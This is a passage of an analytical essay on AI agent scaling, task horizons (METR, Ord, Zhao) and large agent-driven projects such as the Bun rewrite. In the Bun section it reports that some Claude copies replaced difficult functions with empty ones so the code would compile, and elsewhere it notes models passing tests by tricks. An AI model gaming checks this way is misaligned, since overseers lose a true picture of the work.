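*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) repeated the comparison with 13 open models and teams of up to 30 copies.

| Test | One copy is right | At least one of 30 copies is right |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| School mathematics with larger numbers | 18.0% | 28.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 52.4% | 67.7% |
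| School science questions | 83.1% | 88.4% |

A perfect verifier would have captured the whole difference between the two columns, but voting captured almost none of it. These were small models, and most of them had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But voting picks the most common answer, so it would fail for the same reason with any model whose most common answer is wrong.

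### Copies of one model share its mistakes

Averaging works well for crowds of people because they make different mistakes. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the middle guess of a crowd at a fair was within 0.8% of an ox's true weight. Copies of one model have the same training and differ only in their instructions and the randomness in how they choose words. Exact copying is one of the digital advantages, but it makes averaging less useful because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

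Statisticians have a standard correction for overlapping opinions. If the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, then *N* agents count as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents count as 1.9, and adding more can never raise that above two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 101 voters count as about nine.

Discussion can make this worse. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let up to 30 copies read one another's answers and revise their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies produced no more variety than one. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, 30 copies of one model working separately gave answers about as varied as those of six independent agents. When the copies debated, that equivalent fell from six agents to 1.8, because copies adopted the most common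 answer whether or not it was right.

Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit. But in the larger study, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that on questions with one right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best member.

Even for numerical estimates, where averaging cancels random error, using more copies of a model helped only slightly in one test. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and population. One copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of thirty copies did so 33.4% of the time. About 87% of the squared error was a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question, which averaging can't remove.

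### Splitting one job among several agents

Agents can also divide a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison of single agents with teams, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. The teams were small and organised in four ways: working separately, reporting to a coordinator, discussing as equals, or combining a coordinator with discussion. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so any gain had to come from dividing the work, not from extra computing.

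| Work | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

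On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied enormously between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short, and each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

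Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. The threshold explanation would predict the reverse, with copies useless to weak agents and valuable to strong ones. A strong agent has fewer failures left for other agents to prevent, but the team has the overhead of coordination either way. The 45% figure is only a rough guide. A single agent had nearly the same success rate on financial analysis and typed commands, but teams greatly improved results on the first and barely improved them on the second. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded well over 45% of the time, and one kind of team still helped a little. The statistical model behind the figure explained about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, and the tests of bug fixing and typed commands used only 20 tasks each.

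In the same study, success rose roughly in a straight line with the models' scores on a general index of ability, for both teams and single agents. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the rise was accelerating. This favours the multiplier explanation, although the models covered a fairly narrow range of ability.

Studies from 2026 mostly find that adding agents to a team stops helping at a modest team size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as copies of one model join a discussion, while the amount of text they process grows with the square of the number of copies. In abstract algebra and formal logic the initial rise was negligible, and one large Llama model's accuracy fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams a memory of earlier tasks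 and tested one, three, five and seven agents on research problems. Larger teams usually did better, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 five agents overtook seven after about the fifth task.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building web applications, the text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with more. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. But eight agents is the optimum for cost, and a company in a hurry might pay for more.

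### Large projects in 2026

Companies have used far larger teams than these, sometimes with impressive results. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

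This project had excellent verifiers. Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked on the Rust version unchanged. The Rust compiler also checked the code, and at one stage it listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 copies.

Two more copies reviewed every piece of code. They saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. So copies of one model can catch some of each other's mistakes when they have different information and a different job, even though having them vote adds little.

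Sumner also steered the work closely, spending most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. The preparation included about three hours of discussing translation rules with Claude and a trial on three files before the other 1,445. Two minutes into the full run, copies began to undo one another's work through the shared version-control system, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get code to compile, and Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The tests still missed 19 faults that were found after the merge.

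GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent was of similar size, ending with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded such a rewrite before agents existed. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. That sum covers only the AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that a team backed the engineer, who thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

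InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's migration took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as the Bun port. Sumner translated everything at once, while GitHub replaced its code piece by piece in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The projects differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but GitHub's agents seem unlikely to have written code nine times as slowly. The staged approach and human review probably account for much of the difference.

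Rebuilding the source code of old video games shows what happens with and without a strict check. Hobbyists used to spend years on a single game. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that recent models made the work so easy that the people running decomp.dev, a site where volunteers shared their progress, decided to close it. In the strictest form of this hobby, the rebuilt code must compile into exactly the same program as the original. TechSpot (2026), in *Decompilation on Steroids*, says the work suits AI agents partly because this match can be checked automatically.

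Even so, the site's administrator told users that AI speeds up the work given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but also complained about people rushing out barely functional versions of games for new platforms. These versions can't match the original program exactly, so someone has to play them to find out whether they work.

The largest team of agents worked on the problem whose results were hardest to check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work if an agent's hour equalled a person's. A computer can quickly confirm that a pattern is present in the databases, but finding out what the system does requires laboratory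 work, and its function was still unknown as of early October.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports a dispute over how much of the discovery was new and how much was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If people chose where to look, the 950 agents contributed a fast search but not the judgement that directed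 it. Otherwise, this is the best example so far of copies achieving something without a ready-made verifier.

Nobody ran a single copy of the same model for comparison in any of these projects. For Bun, 64 copies worked for 11 days, or 704 copy-days, so as a rough upper bound, one copy would have needed two years to go through the same queue. Copying probably turned a project of many months into one of days, because copies could translate Bun's 1,448 files in parallel. If the model had been unable to translate a file correctly, even two years of work would have produced nothing useful, however many tests there were to reject its mistakes.

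### What speed adds

One copy running 64 times as fast could do everything that 64 copies do by doing their jobs one after another, provided it could keep track of them all. But 64 copies can't always match the one fast copy. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, 64 mathematicians finish it no sooner than one, while a mathematician who thinks 64 times as fast finishes in a sixty-fourth of the time.

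Suppose a project takes one copy of a model 100 hours of work and 20 hours of waiting for people or tests. Several copies can split 60 of the work hours, but the other 40 are steps that must be done in order.

| | Work (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at normal speed | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 copies at normal speed | 46 | 20 | 66 |
| 100 copies at normal speed | 40.6 | 20 | 60.6 |
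| One copy at 10 times the speed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One copy at 100 times the speed | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The total can't fall below 60 hours however many copies are added, or below 20 however fast the model runs. The table overstates the benefit of adding copies because it leaves out coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists overhead that a lone agent avoids, such as passing messages, resolving conflicting versions and waiting for the slowest member.

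The studies of teams did not vary speed by itself, but they suggest that letting one agent think further helps more than adding agents. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five revise their answers twice, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was almost the same with one other agent (26.5 points) as with 29 others (26.6 points). Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason at all, since most of the models had to give their first answer before any explanation.

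As controls in their study of debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some agents their own previous answer instead of their colleagues' answers, and showed others answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone raised scores by as much as 18 points, and real debate differed from it by no more than three. A faster model can reconsider more often before a deadline, so on problems like these, using computing power for speed should help more than using it for extra copies.

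Outside such tests, much of the time is spent waiting. The copies of Claude had drafted most of Bun's new code by the fourth day, but more than half of the 11 days were spent getting the program to pass its tests on every type of computer. Some tests took over a minute, one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. A faster model would not have shortened these delays. At GitHub, people had to review the changes, and writing code faster doesn't make reviewers read faster. The enzyme system's function depends on experiments with real molecules.

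Money or reorganisation can shorten some delays. Bun's engineers split their Linux tests into 60 parts that ran side by side, and a company can decide that certain changes need no human review. The too-early explanation predicts such gains, since they need no better model. Splitting the work can't shorten other delays, such as the time cells take to grow in a dish.

Yudkowsky imagined a mind a million times as fast as a human one. To such a mind, a one-minute test would seem to last almost two years. A more competent mind would have to wait less often. A programmer who gets the code right the first time runs the tests once, and a biologist with a good theory needs fewer experiments than one who tries everything.

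## Do longer task horizons point to a threshold?

Many long jobs have no check on each step, so an agent working alone has to get every important step right or notice when it hasn't. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.5% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. These agents would be hard to tell apart after watching each do a single step.

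An agent's *task horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. Horizons have grown very fast, and the threshold explanation would gain a lot of support if that growth were leading to a point where agents could suddenly do work of almost any length. The table shows what happens to the simple agent above when its error rate keeps halving.

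| Errors per step | Success on a 100-step job | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 88% | 554 steps |

The horizon doubles from each row to the next, with no turning point. Success on the 100-step job rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If that job has the 75% break-even rate from the earlier $10 and $30 example, a firm would reject the first four agents and accept the fifth. A 200-step job reaches break-even one halving later and a 400-step job two halvings later, so the thresholds for using agents on these jobs come one after another.

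### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this reasoning to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its probability of completing a task of *t* minutes is then exp(−*λt*), where *λ* is the failure rate, or hazard rate. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Halving *λ* doubles the horizon. The 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon.

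METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, but the estimate at the time was about 25 minutes. GPT-5 was thus less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

A Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, can fit this. It gives the probability of success as exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), where *s* sets the scale and *κ* the shape. When *κ* is 1 this is Ord's model, and when *κ* is lower, success falls faster over short tasks and more slowly over long ones. A *κ* of about 0.67 matches both of GPT-5's horizons. With that value, GPT-5 would complete about 17% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% if the failure rate were constant.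 *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises fits that put *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people.

Ord changed his mind because of such fits, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task continues. That would matter for the threshold explanation, since an agent whose failure rate falls as it works may be catching its own mistakes.

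Zhao shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 20% chance of getting through each hour of another. If half the tasks are of each kind, it completes about 60% of one-hour tasks and 51% of two-hour tasks. Its risk of failure appears to fall from 40% in the first hour to 14% in the second, even though the hourly risk within each kind of task stays the same. The apparent risk falls because almost all the two-hour successes come from the easier kind.

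Comparing two runs of the same task with one run of a longer task can show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, the agent succeeds in both runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a two-hour task, because it faces the same risk for two hours either way. The matching single task should be longer than two hours if the risk falls during a task, and shorter than two hours if it rises.

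Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published results and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer data, the sign of a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The risk may seem to rise because long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. So these results don't support the idea that the risk falls as an agent works through a task, but they don't rule it out.

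Even the GPT-5 comparison depends on the fit. Zhao's own fit to METR's older data gives GPT-5 a steeper curve, on which the 80% horizon is 29% of the 50% horizon, close to Ord's prediction. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles, found that Ord's curve and METR's curve ranked models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about why agents fail.

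### Agents that repair their own mistakes

The simple agent never recovers from a mistake, but real agents run their code, read the error messages and try again, and this recovery can produce a true threshold.

A hypothetical agent makes a new mistake on 1% of its steps. Because later work builds on earlier work, each uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance per step of causing another. The agent also has some chance per step of finding and fixing each mistake. The table gives the probability that no mistakes remain at the end of the job.

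| Length of job | Fixes each mistake with 4% probability per step | Fixes each mistake with 6% probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 92% | 92% |
| 100 steps | 64% | 75% |
| 500 steps | 27% | 70% |
| 1,000 steps | 10% | 70% |

At 4%, mistakes multiply faster than the agent removes them, and its success rate falls towards zero as jobs get longer. At 6%, the reverse is true, and its success rate levels off at 70%. This small improvement in finding mistakes takes the 50% horizon from about 200 steps to infinity. These numbers are invented, but any process in which mistakes both spread and get repaired has a similar tipping point.

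With such a threshold, success rates on the longest tasks would stop falling as tasks got longer. The 50% horizon would also grow faster and faster before becoming infinite. In the example, it is 130 steps when the agent has a 3% chance per step of fixing each mistake, about 200 at 4% and 620 at 5%, and it becomes infinite just above 5%. The 80% horizon would grow much less, from 34 steps at 4% to 53 at 6%. Anyone who looked only at short tasks, or only at horizons for high success rates, would miss the change.

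METR says that 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which counts against an approaching threshold of this kind. This evidence is weaker than it seems because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, warned in January 2026 that this curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. The curve is also built to fall towards zero for very long tasks, so it can't show success levelling off above zero.

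Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for horizons eventually growing faster than exponentially, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen. The mechanism is plausible for current agents. When METR announced its method in March 2025, it said that agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

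### How METR measures horizons, and what it has found

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. METR then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

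A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes jobs that are trivial to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is therefore a fairly pure measure of competence, because neither greater speed nor running more copies of the agent can lengthen it much.

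METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when they double every seven months.

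| Model | 50% horizon in the January 2026 revision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

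GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% in this revision, although the model was the same. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time has shortened, as it would if a threshold were approaching, but there are more ordinary explanations. METR attributes part of the change in its January revision to the new tasks, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after that revision, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for it. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027,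 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The research organisation Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. If agents had acquired a general ability to correct themselves, we would expect progress to accelerate in work that is harder to check as well.

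### Too few long tasks

METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 similarly complained that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A model's horizon could therefore depend heavily on its skill at a few such tasks.

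Kwa concedes that single measurements are imprecise, and says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he stands by the long-run trend because the task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range, so a two- or threefold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope of the trend line.

A November 2026 reanalysis mostly supports him. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those based on few attempts and those METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

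The reply works well for the average rate of progress but less well for detecting a threshold. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down and keeps its slope. A threshold would show up as a bend at the top of the line, where METR has the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times. Kwa reports a colleague's worry that consistent errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time itself.

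### Training for the test

In the same post, shash42 pointed out that METR had published descriptions of many of the tasks, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar ones, such as cybersecurity contests. This could happen even if the company wasn't trying to cheat. Kwa notes that any task a computer can grade automatically can also be used for training, and that companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating what models can do at real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own, which is hard.

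METR keeps some tasks private, and its staff check suspicious runs for tricks that earn a passing score without completing the task. These precautions stop a model from memorising answers but not from being trained on similar tasks.

METR found similar exponential growth in task horizons outside software. Horizons were about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operated a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in visual computer use. If each field has its own threshold, models are unlikely to reach them all at the same time.

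### Equal ratios are not equal steps

METR's chart spaces every tenfold increase in task length equally. This would be a good scale of competence if each tenfold increase made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of 26 models had solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time humans take.

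Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. While models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability produced a large gain in horizon.

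The same thing could happen beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. If three-month tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a model that can do week-long tasks may soon be able to do three-month ones without any unusual improvement. On METR's chart this would look like a leap in competence. A company whose projects fell within that range would still experience a threshold, since a slightly better model could take on most of them at once. If difficulty instead rises steeply beyond 30 hours, horizons will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at their usual rate.

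Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. One more point on a benchmark may require a small improvement or a huge one. If he is right, the shape of a capability chart can't by itself show that AI has suddenly become more competent. Researchers would have to compare horizons with other evidence, such as whether people start giving agents longer jobs.

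### Work that is hard to grade

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear goals, automatic scoring and little need for background knowledge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR scored its tasks on 16 features that make work messy. The average task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than eight. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

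The November update added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both reports can be true only if a design could pass the bar without being useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

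Even on the more favourable reading, these results don't look like a sudden threshold, since the best models went from clearly failing to barely passing in a year when their horizons on checkable tasks grew several-fold. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

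OpenAI has estimated what share of its researchers' delegated tasks agents complete without anyone stepping in, The Rundown AI reports in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

As a rough estimate, a logistic curve through the two results for October, each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 2 hours 15 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. However, two points are little evidence for a curve, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise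 the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If both kinds of task broke even at 50%, agents would already be well past the threshold for monitoring and far below it for writing that code, which an average of 46% would not show.

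In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, Naam finds that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. When Naam uses the best model from any company instead of matching models, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which implies that the latter is about 12 minutes.

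The short end of this comparison looks plausible, since the rough curve through OpenAI's October figures crosses 80% at about 16 minutes. The long end is much less certain, because METR did not measure it. Naam inferred it from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and one objection addressed in the essay is that this index may be the wrong measure. An error in converting index scores to a horizon would make the ratio wrong too. Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders can't check.

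Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR can reject a task that nobody manages to do, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when it is wrong. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon while affecting the 50% horizon much less.

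The two sets of task lengths are also measured differently. METR times people who are new to each task, and says that professionals who already know a project would probably be faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a newcomer most of a day, because the researcher already knows the code and what colleagues have tried. The agent often lacks that knowledge too. Part of the gap may therefore arise because OpenAI's tasks are harder than METR tasks of the same stated length.

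A gap is still credible, but 33 is a weak estimate of its size. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original ones. If the gap stayed the same, horizons for real work would lag behind METR's but grow just as fast. Naam argues that it is widening, which would mean that part of the growth on METR's chart does not carry over to real work.

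The OpenAI figures also bear on the too-early explanation. OpenAI's researchers had already chosen to delegate these tasks, yet agents needed help with or failed at more than half of those in the two-to-four-hour range, so slow adoption can't account for the result. Some of the failures may still have come from the setting, if agents lacked background knowledge that the company could have written down for them. The agents could also be well worth using even if they complete only 46% of tasks without help, because researchers can often see quickly whether an experiment ran properly, and quick checks lower the break-even rate.

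### What horizons can and cannot separate

So far, task horizons fit the multiplier explanation best, if "competence" means skill at work that computers can check. They have grown steadily for years, with no jump to suggest that agents had begun correcting mistakes faster than they make them. The doubling time has shortened, but more training on checkable work is enough to explain that.

This evidence bears much more on thresholds in competence than on thresholds in use. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. On a Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.67, it would be under two minutes. Such an agent could complete half of all two-day tasks and still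 be unsafe to leave alone with a ten-minute one. Longer horizons would then mostly benefit work with good verifiers, where the agent can fail and try again.

Nobody yet knows which of these figures is more accurate. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 tasks at each length, all very different from one another, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

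Longer horizons don't necessarily mean less human work either. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To learn how much time agents save, Kwa says, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves. Testing the too-early explanation also requires evidence of that kind, because METR's tests contain no firms, customers or colleagues. Even a one-month horizon on METR's chart wouldn't show whether companies had reorganised around agents or ignored them.

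The question about error correction is easier to test directly. Zhao suggests giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task, running each several times, and planting mistakes along the way. If agents usually found the planted mistakes before other work depended on them, and success stopped falling as the task grew longer, that would be much stronger evidence of a threshold than another doubling of the task horizon.

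## Can AI systems make money without human help?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring rule, and nobody has to want the result. An agent that runs a business has to work out what people will pay for, plan how to supply it, bargain with people whose interests differ from its own, and keep going for months after the first plan fails. If it reliably makes a profit, it has probably done all of this reasonably well.

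Earnings also have a natural turning point, which comes when a copy of a model earns more than it costs to run. Its income can then help to pay for more copies without outside investment. Suppose a copy costs $100 a month, including computing, supplies and human help. A thousand copies start work, and each month they spend all their income on running copies for the next month.

| Monthly takings per copy | Copies after one year | Copies after five years |
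|---|---|---|
| $90 | 282 | 2 |
| $98 | 785 | 298 |
| $102 | 1,268 | 3,281 |
| $110 | 3,138 | about 304,000 |

At $98 the copies slowly die out, and at $102 they slowly multiply. This *self-funding condition* is a real threshold, but it would be easy to miss because the copies take almost three years to double at $102, compared with about seven months at $110.

The table assumes that each new copy finds customers as good as the last one's. If monthly revenue per copy started at $110 and fell by $1 for every 500 copies added, the copies would stop multiplying at 6,000. One profitable vending machine is therefore only weak evidence that ten thousand would be profitable.

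Self-funding is a stricter condition than break-even reliability. A firm can profit from an agent even if the firm supplies the customers, the contracts and much of the judgement, whereas an agent that funds itself has to supply these or pay someone who can.

### Suleyman's test

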